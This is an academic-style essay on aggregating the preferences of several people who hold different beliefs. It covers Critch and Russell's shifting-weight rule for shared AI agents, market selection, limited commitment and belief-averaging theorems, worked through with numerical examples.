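Critch points out that taking the coin literally leads to a strange conclusion. Either Alice is right about the world and her utility function is the correct one to pursue, or Bob is right about both. Neither of them has to believe this, since the coin is only a device in the proof. But Critch speculates that if a person's mind worked roughly this way, learning facts about the world might feel like finding answers to moral questions.

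### Treating probabilities as degrees of caring

We can also remove the disagreement about facts by redescribing it as a disagreement about values, which is known as "probability as caring". Someone who thinks a coin is 90% likely to land heads makes the same choices as someone who thinks it is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. Similarly, we can say Bob shares Alice's 90% probability of red but cares more about what happens if the cake is green. To leave his choices unchanged, we multiply his utility in each state by his probability for that state divided by hers, which is 1/9 if the cake is red and 9 if it is green. He now cares 81 times as much about what happens if the cake is green as about what happens if it is red.

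Alice and Bob then have a common prior, and the robot can add up their rewritten utilities with fixed weights. A whole cake is worth 30 to Alice whatever its colour, but to Bob it is worth 3.3 if it is red and 270 if it is green. With equal weights, the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, as before. Dividing the rule in Theorem 3 by Alice's likelihood does the same thing, because it moves the change in the weights into Bob's utility function.

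The trick fails if Alice is certain that the cake is red, because we would have to divide by her probability of green, which is zero. We can avoid this by using an average of their priors as the common one, since it gives some probability to anything that either of them considers possible. Alice's rewritten utility for a green cake is then zero. In advance, she doesn't mind what happens if the cake is green, so it is efficient to promise Bob all of any green cake, along with everything the robot does afterwards. If the cake turns out to be green, her weight becomes zero permanently.

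Rewriting the utilities also makes it harder to choose fair weights by rescaling. Suppose we rescale each rewritten utility function to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, Alice's runs from 0 to 30 and Bob's from 0 to 270, so this effectively gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. The robot then gives her all of a red cake and half of a green one. If we had used Bob's prior as the common one, he would have had the advantage instead. Alice and Bob have mirror-image beliefs and tastes, so the unequal treatment comes only from the arbitrary choice of whose prior to use.

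A more basic limit is that the description is accurate only for choices Bob makes with his current beliefs. If the baker told him the cake was red, a Bob who expected green would change his mind, but a Bob who merely cared more about green cakes would still care about them just as much. Critch told Filan that we should usually leave people's preferences as they are, whereas sharing information can improve their beliefs. If we describe every forecast as a preference, we overlook this chance to improve beliefs.

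### What the theorem assumes

Critch and Russell represent each agent's view of the world as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model in which hidden states change over time, partly in response to actions, and the decision-maker sees only observations. Alice and Bob can disagree about which hidden states exist, how they change and how reliable the robot's sensors are. But their models must have the same possible observations, actions and number of time steps. If the robot reported a blue cake and Alice had never considered that possibility, her model would not define a likelihood for that observation.

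The theorem also assumes that each agent's prior is known. One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* objected that people might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another suggested looking at models that allow for imprecise probabilities. Critch told Filan that whenever two people seem to disagree persistently, talking for longer tends to reveal that they had misunderstood each other, so they didn't really know what they disagreed about. A further difficulty is that agents may gain by misreporting their beliefs.

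The robot must also remember what it has seen. If it looks at the cake on Monday but forgets the colour before dividing the cake on Tuesday, it cannot settle the bet, and the best it can do for both agents is to split the cake in half. It can track the weights without a full record by multiplying each agent's weight by the probability that the agent gave to each new observation. It also has to update both agents' beliefs about what will happen next.

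The agreement has to be binding, because Bob would want to back out once he saw a red cake. If Alice and Bob knew that the loser could reset the weights to be equal and get half the cake, they would each expect 20 instead of 27. Being able to commit therefore gives each of them an expected gain of 7 before they see the cake, but leaves the loser 20 worse off afterwards.

### A robot on a frozen lake

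Desai and colleagues call their framework negotiable reinforcement learning. They tested it in FrozenLake, a simple simulated grid where an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal. They added a second goal and gave the agent two principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

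The agent started with a weight for each principal, which it treated as its probability of being in that principal's version of the world. Desai and colleagues used an approximate planning method to compute a policy for 331 possible values of this belief, then ran the policy once in a world without slipping and once in a world with slipping.

In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2 in the top right corner. Each successful move was evidence for the first principal's belief. By frame 9 the agent had made eight successful moves, and it turned downwards towards goal 1. The second principal had given each of those moves a probability of 0.8, so the likelihood of all eight was 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, compared with 1 for the first principal. If the two had started with equal weights, the first would have had about 86% of the total weight by then.

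In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. If the first principal had instead given slips a probability of 0.001, that principal's weight would have fallen by a factor of 200 relative to the second's, but 24 successful moves in a row would have restored it.

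Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward that the losing principal would expect at each point in a run. From each point, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey in the world that principal believed in, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned at frame 9, then fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal could see straight away that the agent would never reach goal 1.

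The experiment shows that a planner can follow the rule and that its behaviour changes as the theorem predicts, but it is weak evidence about anything harder. The agent could always see exactly where it was, although the theory is about worlds it can only partly observe, and one reviewer asked for a test in such a world. Another reviewer pointed out that the agent doesn't learn from rewards in the usual sense of reinforcement learning, because it plans with models it has from the start. Desai and colleagues don't report how an agent with fixed weights would have done, so the runs don't measure how much the principals gained from letting the weights move.

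### AI systems that serve several people

Designers of an AI system for several people can easily overlook the role of beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of building AI to satisfy aggregated preferences, mentions in a footnote that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually ask people to compare pairs of responses. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the AI to produce responses with high predicted rewards. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this method treats the people giving feedback as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

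Halpern and colleagues explain that when people really disagree, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and no restriction on the reward for each response. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

In the cake example, suppose that half of the people giving feedback are in Alice's position and half are in Bob's. If they can see the cake's colour when they compare ways of dividing it, every comparison splits them evenly. All three divisions then get the same reward, so the feedback doesn't favour the bet. If they compare complete policies before seeing the colour, everyone prefers the bet to halving the cake, and the bet scores higher than half each, all to Alice or all to Bob. The feedback can therefore reveal the gains from a difference in beliefs only if people judge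 complete policies before the evidence arrives.

A single reward can also mix what people want with what they expect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars partly by how well they expect each to age. The choice depends on both taste and a forecast, and common methods of learning rewards can fail to separate the two.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study forecasts about the AI itself. In one example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Which road someone prefers depends on how well they think the car will drive.

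We can add numbers to see what is lost when two people share the car. Suppose Alice and Bob both value arriving early at 10, arriving late at 6 and crashing at −100. The safe road always gets them there late. Alice thinks the car has a 1% chance of crashing on the cliff road, so the cliff road is worth 8.9 to her. Bob thinks the chance is 10%, so it is worth −1 to him. If the car learns one score for each road by averaging Alice's and Bob's values, the cliff road scores 3.95 and the safe road scores 6.

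The car then takes the safe road, which may be sensible for now. But suppose years of driving show that it almost never crashes on cliff roads. If the car had stored Bob's forecast separately, it could update the forecast, and both owners would prefer the cliff road. With only a score of 3.95, it cannot tell that Bob objected to the risk of crashing and not to the view. It would also have no record of whose prediction had been better, so it could not shift the weights even if Alice and Bob had agreed to that.

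Dandekar and colleagues model how people compare behaviours, using one term for what the person wants and a separate term for how the person expects the AI to act afterwards. In their study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an AI's abilities significantly changed which behaviours they preferred. In simulations, training usually worked best when the beliefs behind the feedback were close to the AI's real abilities. The model is meant to correct one person's mistaken beliefs, so it doesn't cover cases where several people have different beliefs and none of them will give theirs up.

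*TruthSplit* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to sort the disagreements in an argument by whether they come from different values, definitions, assumptions or priorities. It also identifies where two lines of reasoning first diverge. This could help people find out whether they disagree about facts before they negotiate. But its category for assumptions includes moral assumptions as well as factual ones, and the tool doesn't choose actions.

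*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that developers are wrong to treat disagreement as informative only on subjective questions. When medical experts label the same clinical data differently, their disagreement can carry information about the right answer. Adding up their answers as though each were a preference would lose this information.

None of these systems keeps a separate forecast for each user and adjusts the users' weights as the evidence comes in. Yang and colleagues come closest to the case of one assistant serving several users. They tested how well 26 language models follow conflicting instructions, protect private information and schedule meetings. In each test they fixed the users' priorities and utilities in advance, and left more general ways of combining preferences to future work. A model could do well on all three tests without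 handling two users who want the same result but expect different actions to achieve it.

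## Who keeps influence over time and whether the losing side stays in

With shifting weights, the robot settles a small bet between Alice and Bob every time it observes something. Critch told Filan that an agent with inaccurate beliefs about what the system will observe keeps losing these bets, so its weight continues to fall. How quickly the weight falls depends on how much worse that agent's predictions are than the other's.

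### How fast the weights move

Suppose the robot watches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Alice is certain that the chance of heads is 60%, Bob is certain that it is 50%, and they start with equal weights. Each head multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The natural logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.182 with each head and falls by 0.223 with each tail. On average it rises by 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020 per toss.

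After 100 tosses with exactly 60 heads, Alice's weight is 7.5 times Bob's, and he has 12% of the total. After 500 tosses with 300 heads, he has 0.004%. Luck can keep Bob ahead at first. He has an 18% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, which happens if no more than 55 are heads. After 500 tosses, his chance is about 1%.

More generally, let $\rho(s)$ be the true probability of observation $s$, and let $p_A(s)$ and $p_B(s)$ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give it. If the observations are independent and nobody changes their forecast, the average change in the log of Alice's weight relative to Bob's is

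$$\sum_s \rho(s)\log\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)} \;=\; I(p_B) - I(p_A), \qquad I(p) = \sum_s \rho(s)\log\frac{\rho(s)}{p(s)}.$$

The quantity $I(p)$, called relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly a forecast fits the truth. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Alice gains weight as long as her forecast fits better than Bob's, even if hers is wrong. Two forecasts can miss by the same number of percentage points and still fit differently. If Alice put the chance of heads at 70%, she and Bob would both be wrong by 10 points, but her divergence would be 0.0226 and his 0.0201, so her weight would slowly shrink.

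If two forecasts fit equally badly, the weights never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but Alice thinks the chance of heads is 60% and Bob thinks it is 40%. Alice has 98% of the weight whenever heads lead by ten, and Bob has 98% whenever tails lead by ten. After 100 tosses, the chance that one side leads by at least ten is more than one in three.

### How doubt protects an agent

Bob loses nearly everything because he never considers that he might be wrong. The table shows what would happen if he were less certain. The second Bob starts with a 10% probability that Alice is right about the coin and a 90% probability that it is fair. The third starts by treating every chance of heads as equally plausible and learns from the tosses. In every case, Alice is certain that the chance of heads is 60%, and exactly 60% of the tosses are heads.

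| Tosses | Bob is certain the coin is fair | Bob gives Alice's view 10% | Bob starts with no idea and learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 46% | 27% |
| 100 | 12% | 18% | 11% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 9% | 5% |

The second Bob's share never falls below 9%, because his likelihood for any run of tosses is at least a tenth of Alice's. The third Bob does worst at first, because he spreads his probability over many wrong answers. His losses slow once he has learned the approximate chance of heads, but his share still shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. Alice knew the chance of heads from the start, so he never makes up for his early mistakes.

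### From weights to shares of a good

A low weight matters most when the agents want the same scarce thing. Suppose that after each toss the robot divides a litre of juice, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the amount they get. With current weights $W_A$ and $W_B$, the robot chooses Alice's share $x$ to maximise

$$W_A \log x + W_B \log(1-x).$$

The best choice satisfies $W_A/x = W_B/(1-x)$, so $x = W_A/(W_A+W_B)$. Each person's share of the juice is their share of the total weight. This share is also the probability that a Bayesian observer who started with the initial weights as probabilities would give to that person's theory of the coin.

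With other utility functions, Bob's share shrinks at a different speed. If each person's utility is minus one divided by their amount of juice, the ratio of their shares is the square root of the ratio of their weights. Bob then gets 27% of the juice after 100 tosses and 0.6% after 500. If they are dividing cakes with the utilities from the original example, he gets nothing once his weight falls below a third, which typically takes about 35 tosses. But if both of them want the robot to keep the house warm, Bob stays warm however small his weight becomes.

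### What markets select for

The same arithmetic appears in financial markets. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes traders with logarithmic utility who buy assets that each pay out in one state of the world. Their shares of wealth follow Bayes' rule, even though nobody in the market keeps track of likelihoods. If Alice and Bob have equal wealth, the asset that pays 1 if the coin lands heads costs 0.55, the average of their forecasts. Alice puts 60% of her investment into it and Bob puts in 50% of his. If the coin lands heads, Alice ends up with 0.6/1.1 = 54.5% of the wealth, which is also her share of the weight under the robot's rule.

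The older idea that markets reward good forecasters holds only under certain conditions. In earlier work, Blume and Easley showed that when all traders save at the same rate, the most accurate need not become the richest. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and proved that, among those who discount the future equally, the market drives out those who make inaccurate predictions.

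In his lecture slides *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, Beker (2016) lists the main conditions: traders maximise expected utility, their incomes stay within fixed bounds, and they can trade claims on every possible event. Sandroni also uses a strict definition of accuracy, which requires a trader's forecasts about the entire future to approach the truth. The Bob who learns the coin's bias from scratch fails this test because he always gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 60%.

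Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the result to every Pareto optimal allocation of consumption, so it also covers a robot that shares out a good efficiently without a market. They show that only beliefs and discount factors (how much an agent values utility one period from now compared with utility today) determine who keeps a share in the long run. Attitudes to risk don't matter, even for agents who would find ending up with nothing infinitely bad. Bob agrees to a policy that leaves him with almost nothing after a long run of 60% heads because he is sure that such a run won't happen.

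A more patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. In *The Market Organism*, the trader with the highest value of $\log\beta - I(p)$ survives, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. If Alice's discount factor is 0.96 and Bob's is 0.99, his greater patience gives him an advantage of 0.031 per toss, which exceeds the 0.020 she gains from her greater accuracy. She gets more of the juice early on, but he ends up with nearly all of it.

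The result can also fail when agents can't bet on everything. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) simulate two people whose incomes switch at random between one third and two thirds of a fixed total. Each is equally likely to have the high income, but the second person believes their own income will be low 55% of the time. If both can trade claims on every event, the second person's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods. If they can trade only a risk-free bond, it rises from 0.492 to 0.526, because the second person saves for bad times that come less often than expected. An agent with wrong beliefs can therefore gain influence if the agreement limits what the two sides can stake on their beliefs.

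### When the loser would rather leave

Critch and Russell require both sides to still uphold the contract once its bets are settled, which may be hard to achieve. They note that the people an AI system serves usually keep living in its environment and may keep some control over it, but leave this to future work. For example, Bob might unplug the robot, withdraw his money or build a rival system.

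Bob and Alice would not both agree to tear up the contract. At every point, the robot's plan for the rest of time maximises a weighted sum of the utility each of them now expects, so it stays Pareto optimal as long as both weights are positive. A commitment device therefore only has to stop one side from leaving or interfering. In the cake example, Bob could put down a deposit worth more than 15 to him, which he would lose if he backed out after seeing a red cake. A merger like the one Wei Dai suggested is a more drastic device.

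If Bob is stubborn, he may stay in the agreement longer than we would expect from his losses. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, his weight is 12%, but he still believes that the coin is fair, so he expects another 100 tosses to bring his weight back to about half. In the simulation by Blume and colleagues, the losing side also blames its losses on bad luck and expects to own almost everything eventually. The Bob who learns has a similar weight after 100 tosses but puts the chance of heads at 59.8%. He doesn't expect to recover, so he has more reason to leave. If the robot relies on the loser's optimism to keep him in the agreement, sharing evidence with him may end the agreement.

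### What it costs to keep everyone willing to stay

If nothing binds the loser to the agreement, the robot has to make staying worthwhile. Suppose that after seeing the cake's colour, Alice and Bob can each still insist on tossing a coin for the whole cake, and that the toss is worth 15 to each of them. If the cake is red, the robot must give Bob an expected 15. It does this best by halving the cake with 75% probability and otherwise giving Alice all of it, drawing lots and handing over the cake in one step so that nobody can object to the draw. Alice then expects 22.5. If the cake is green, the roles are swapped, so before seeing the colour each of them expects 0.9 × 22.5 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.75. This is better than the 20 they would each get from always halving the cake, but it gives up three quarters of the gain from the full bet, which is worth 27.

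Economists call this a problem of limited commitment. *Stochastic Stability of Monotone Economies in Regenerative Environments* (2014) describes a standard model, due to Kocherlakota, that researchers often apply to farming villages. Two farmers with uncertain harvests help each other in bad years, but either can stop at any time and live on their own harvest from then on. For each harvest outcome, some range of relative weights keeps both farmers willing to continue. If these ranges overlap, the farmers can choose a weight that lies in all of them and share risk efficiently forever. If they don't, the weights have to change to keep whoever has had a good harvest from leaving, even though the farmers agree about all the probabilities.

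Disagreement makes this harder, because the efficient weights can drift out of any range. *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability* (Beker and Espino, 2015) works out the best policy for two agents who have different beliefs and can each leave permanently. After each observation, the policy updates the weights by the agents' likelihoods, as in Critch and Russell's rule. If the update would take an agent's weight below the minimum that keeps it in the agreement, the policy sets the weight to that minimum and continues from there. The minimum depends on the current state and the agent's beliefs.

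Suppose Alice and Bob each need a weight of at least 20% to stay. In a typical run of the 60% coin, Bob reaches this floor after about 69 tosses. Further heads don't reduce his weight, and seven tails in a row would give him the larger weight. Without a floor, he would need 46 tails in a row after 500 typical tosses. The floor therefore also makes the weights a less complete record of who predicted better.

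Beker and Espino prove that if the two agents never revise their beliefs and those beliefs differ in a suitable way, the weights keep fluctuating and each agent's share of consumption always stays above some fixed positive level, so the worse forecaster is no longer driven out of the market. They also report that, for a large class of differing beliefs, policies of this kind are never fully Pareto optimal. In the juice example, a 20% floor means that neither Alice nor Bob can ever get more than 80% of the juice. Each expected to end up with nearly all of it, so the floor makes both worse off by the beliefs they held when they signed.

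### Whether better predictions should buy more influence

The rule gives Alice more say over everything the robot does, including decisions that have nothing to do with coins, even though misjudging a coin doesn't make Bob's preferences less important. Forecasting skill also depends on education, data and money, so the rule may turn existing advantages into control over an AI system's goals. Filan suggested that people already accept institutions that reward accurate beliefs, such as the stock market. Critch answered that many people object to the stock market partly because it concentrates wealth among those with powerful institutions to help them predict. He said he didn't want to lock the future into an arrangement that leaves many people or value systems without a say.

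One defence of the rule is that Bob chose these terms because he thought they favoured him. At the start, he expected Alice's weight to shrink almost exactly as fast as she expected his to, and he would have kept his winnings if he had won. Without the bet, there might also have been no agreement at all, which Critch thinks could be worse if it leads countries to fight over AI. Critch describes this as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness.

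This defence is strongest when both sides understand the bet and can bear to lose it. Critch gives an example of a deal that meets neither condition well. He agrees to record a podcast because he trusts the recording software, but the host knows that the company behind it violates people's privacy. Both like the plan, but he likes it only because he is misinformed, and his neighbours may lose their privacy too if the recording picks up their conversations. He worries that people might sign up to a negotiated AI system in the same way. *New paper*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) blog post about Critch's earlier version of the rule, suggests letting agents trade some control for information, but notes that it isn't clear how to do this in practice.

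A bet can also leave both sides worse off. Blume and colleagues consider two people with logarithmic utility, one who thinks the first of two states has a 60% probability and one who thinks it has a 40% probability. Their efficient deal gives the first person 60% of a good in that state and 40% in the other, and the second person gets the rest. If the state's true probability is between about 45% and 55%, an equal split would have given both people higher expected utility under that probability. Their consent doesn't remove this loss, because each agreed on the basis of a forecast that was too extreme.

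Blume and colleagues therefore see a case for limits on trading. A borrowing limit caps how much wealth a person can lose, while a transaction cost only slows the losses. Similarly, a shared robot could guarantee each person a minimum weight or change the weights more slowly. Halving the speed would leave Bob with 0.6% of the weight after 500 tosses instead of 0.004%, so only the minimum protects him permanently. But he wouldn't ask for it when he signs, because he expects Alice to be the one who needs it.

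## Averaging the beliefs and refusing to honour bets

A minimum weight limits how much Alice and Bob can lose by betting on their disagreements, but they can still bet. The group can refuse to honour such bets if it goes back to procedure (a), with an average of its members' probabilities as the single group belief and one summed utility. It will then sometimes reject a plan that every member wants. Defenders of this approach accept this because they think some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect.

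### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both are 85% sure that they will win. Each therefore expects

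$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10,$$

and both prefer the duel to no duel. But if we average their beliefs, each man has a 50% chance of winning and expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A group that uses the averaged belief rejects the duel, however it weights the two men's utilities.

The men want opposite results, and the duel appeals to both only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify a duel. They add that they aren't arguing against holding the duel, which is a separate question. They also cite a similar case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but the panel's average utilities and average probabilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide.

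### Whether agreement is a reason

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, dating from 1997) gives a general argument against deferring to this kind of agreement. An outside observer needs reasons to rank one option above another. People's preference for an option isn't itself a reason, so the observer has to look at why they prefer it. If their reasons contradict each other, the observer can't accept all of them, and the agreement provides no guidance. This doesn't mean the observer should oppose what people want.

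In Mongin's main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to bring so much trade that the country's backward way of life will disappear. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't use this unanimous support to justify funding the bridge.

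Agreements like this don't require large differences in belief. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 70% and Bob puts it at 60%. Consider the event that it rains and a random number generator with a 77% chance of success also succeeds. Alice gives this event a probability of 54%, and Bob gives it 46%. If Alice prefers tea and Bob prefers coffee, both would choose tea if the event happens and coffee if it doesn't over the reverse. Mongin shows that two people with opposite tastes for some pair of outcomes can always find such a choice if their probabilities differ at all and they can divide events finely enough.

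The argument is less persuasive when only one person has anything at stake, for example when a group uses its averaged forecast of rain to overrule Alice's choice between gambles with her own book. There are no opposed tastes to cancel out in that case, so anyone defending the group must argue that its forecast is better than hers.

### A theorem that leads to averaging

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to acts for which all the agents agree on the probability of every outcome. If every agent is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. This restriction excludes the duel, because the men disagree about who will probably win.

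They assume that the agents and the group all maximise expected utility, and that any event with a positive probability can split into less likely ones. Under these assumptions, the group satisfies the restricted condition if and only if its probability and utility function have the form

$$P_G = \sum_i v_i P_i, \quad \sum_i v_i = 1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_G = c_0 + \sum_i w_i U_i.$$

The condition applies only where all the agents agree on the probabilities, so it is surprising that it determines anything about the group's beliefs. The proof starts with an event $E$ that every agent considers 50% likely. Every agent is therefore indifferent between getting $x$ if $E$ happens and $y$ otherwise, and getting $y$ if $E$ happens and $x$ otherwise. The group must be indifferent too, so if it values $x$ and $y$ differently, it must also consider $E$ 50% likely.

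Now suppose Alice gives events $F$ and $G$ a probability of 0.7 each and Bob gives them 0.4 each, but the group gives $F$ 0.6 and $G$ 0.5. Lyapunov's theorem implies that some event has, for each agent and for the group, a probability halfway between those of $F$ and "not $G$". For Alice this is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, and for Bob it is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. For the group it is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, which contradicts the previous step. The group must therefore give $F$ and $G$ the same probability, and in general its probability for an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for it.

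Given two events, Lyapunov's theorem also provides a third whose probability is any other mixture of theirs that we choose, in the same proportions for everyone. The group's probability must therefore be a linear function of the agents' probabilities. The weights sum to 1 because everyone, including the group, assigns probability 1 to the event that something happens. Finally, for every probability there is an event to which all the agents assign that probability, so we can use these events to build any lottery and apply Harsanyi's theorem to get $U_G$.

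The theorem doesn't require the weights to be positive. If Alice thinks rain is 70% likely and Bob thinks it is 60% likely, weights of 2 and −1 give the group a probability of 80%, higher than either of theirs. The theorem also allows the group to copy one agent. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions, which Harsanyi and Mongin had already introduced, would make all the weights positive.

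The weights on beliefs can also differ from the weights on utilities. The group could rely mostly on Alice's forecasts because she has a better record, but still count her interests and Bob's equally. This is impossible with shifting weights, because an agent who predicts better also gains more say over what the robot pursues.

### Which agreements the group still has to respect

Later work changes the condition in different ways. The table compares the 2004 result with those in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Billot and Qu, 2021), *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020), and *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024). It also includes results by Danan and colleagues and by Kurata and Nakamura for agents with ranges of probabilities.

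| Source | What the group must respect | What the group ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and colleagues (2004) | shared indifference when all agents agree on the probabilities | weighted sums of beliefs and utilities, perhaps with negative weights |
| Billot and Qu | shared preferences, judged by beliefs that society can consider reasonable | weighted averages of beliefs and of utilities, with no negative weights |
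| Brandl | six conditions, some of which link the group's choices across different sets of preferences | the plain average of beliefs, and the plain sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Pivato and Tchouante, on utilities | shared preferences about events whose probabilities nearly everyone would agree on | a weighted sum of utilities, with any belief |
| Pivato and Tchouante, on beliefs | shared preferences between acts with the same two outcomes, which everyone ranks alike | a weighted average of beliefs, with any way of combining utilities |
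| Danan and colleagues | shared preferences when the agents' tastes agree | a weighted sum of utilities, and only probabilities that are averages of the agents' |
| Kurata and Nakamura | shared refusals to endorse an option when the agents' tastes agree | at least one average of every combination of the agents' probabilities |

Brandl criticises the 2004 theorem for letting the user choose new weights for every group. If there are at least as many agents as outcomes, almost any utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, so the theorem may not constrain what the group should want. Brandl therefore compares what the group does before and after its members' preferences change. Suppose the group is indifferent between two acts, and a member who had been indifferent between all outcomes starts to prefer one of the acts. The group must then prefer that act too, provided the member's new belief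 gives the outcomes of both acts the same probabilities as the group's belief did.

Brandl's conditions fix the weights, but the proof needs at least three agents and four outcomes. Brandl leaves open whether the result holds for two agents. Brandl's rule scales everyone's utilities to the same range, which doesn't ensure participation, as the earlier example of Alice and Bob's unequal resources showed. Brandl compares the rule with one that Yves Sprumont derived in 2019, which scales utilities in the same way but calculates each agent's expected utility with that agent's own beliefs. Sprumont's rule satisfies the full Pareto principle, and would choose the cake bet where Brandl's would cut the cake in half.

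Pivato and Tchouante object to settling beliefs and utilities with the same theorem. The probability of a flood seems to be a factual question, while how much each person's losses should count is an ethical one. To separate the two questions, they use events like "the tenth decimal digit of tomorrow's temperature is 0". People with very different weather forecasts could still agree that this has a probability of about 10%. A group that respects shared preferences about such events has to add up its members' utilities, but it can take its beliefs from an expert, a market or any other source.

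### What an average can lose

Averaging can discard information even when everyone has the same goal. Suppose an urn contains nine black balls for every white one. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and both draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them at 10%. The averaged belief is also 10%. But an observer who knows how the draws work can tell from these answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

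Mongin uses an urn like this to argue that a group shouldn't always adopt a probability judgement that all its members share. Pivato and Tchouante make a related objection to the restricted Pareto condition, which is that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows. In the urn example, Alice and Bob agree exactly on the 10%, so the group must adopt it under the 2004 theorem.

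A geometric average would do better here. To calculate it, we multiply Alice's and Bob's probabilities for each possible pair of draws, take the square root and rescale the results to sum to 1. Alice has ruled out every pair in which she drew black, and Bob has done the same for his own draw. The only pair left is two white balls, so the group becomes certain of the right answer. But if one agent wrongly rules something out, the group does too.

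Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric average also gives the same result whether the group combines its members' beliefs before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Alice thinks a project has a 90% chance of success and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. They then get a test result that both consider twice as likely if the project will succeed than if it will fail. Alice's probability rises to 94.7% and Bob's to 57.1%, which average 75.9%. If the group had instead averaged first, it would have updated from 65% to 78.8%. A group that needs 77% confidence would therefore go ahead only if it averaged first. According to Brandl, Franz Dietrich proved in 2019 that requiring the order not to matter, along with continuity and a weaker version of the restricted condition, leads to geometric averages of beliefs and weighted sums of utilities.

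When agents have ranges of probabilities, the group risks becoming more confident than its members. Kurata and Nakamura describe a reform that is worth 30 to both Ann and Bob if things go well and −70 if they go badly, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 70%. Ann puts that chance between 60% and 80%, and Bob puts it between 20% and 30%, so neither is willing to endorse the reform. Danan and colleagues' condition would let the group settle on exactly 80% and adopt it. Kurata and Nakamura's condition rules this out by requiring the group to also consider some probability between 30% and 60%. This problem doesn't arise in their 2026 paper on risk, where the agents agree about all the probabilities and the group combines only their tastes.

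Averaging may also be hard to reconcile with caution. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers a planner who adds up utilities but worries that people's beliefs are wrong or distorted. In general, such a planner adopts one person's beliefs rather than combining everyone's. Averaging is possible only if people have different tastes and share some beliefs.

### Trades that a shared belief could justify

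A group can refuse bets without having a complete ranking of its options. In their 2014 paper on betting, Gilboa and colleagues propose a test for a single trade. Everyone the trade affects must prefer it by their own beliefs, and there must also be one probability distribution, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. The duel fails because each man needs a chance of winning above 5/6, and no single distribution can give that to both. The cake bet fails in the same way when the alternative is half each.

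Many trades pass even though the parties disagree. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to provide the $1 million in return for half the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They make the deal because Barry is better able to bear the risk. Many shared beliefs would justify it, since Barry would gain on average at any chance of success above 1/6 and Agnes risks nothing.

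Gilboa and colleagues show that this test can be restated using weighted sums. They prove that a shared belief can justify a trade if and only if, for every set of weights on the people involved, the trade raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. With equal weights, the duel lowers the sum from 0 to −2 whoever wins, so no shared belief can justify it.

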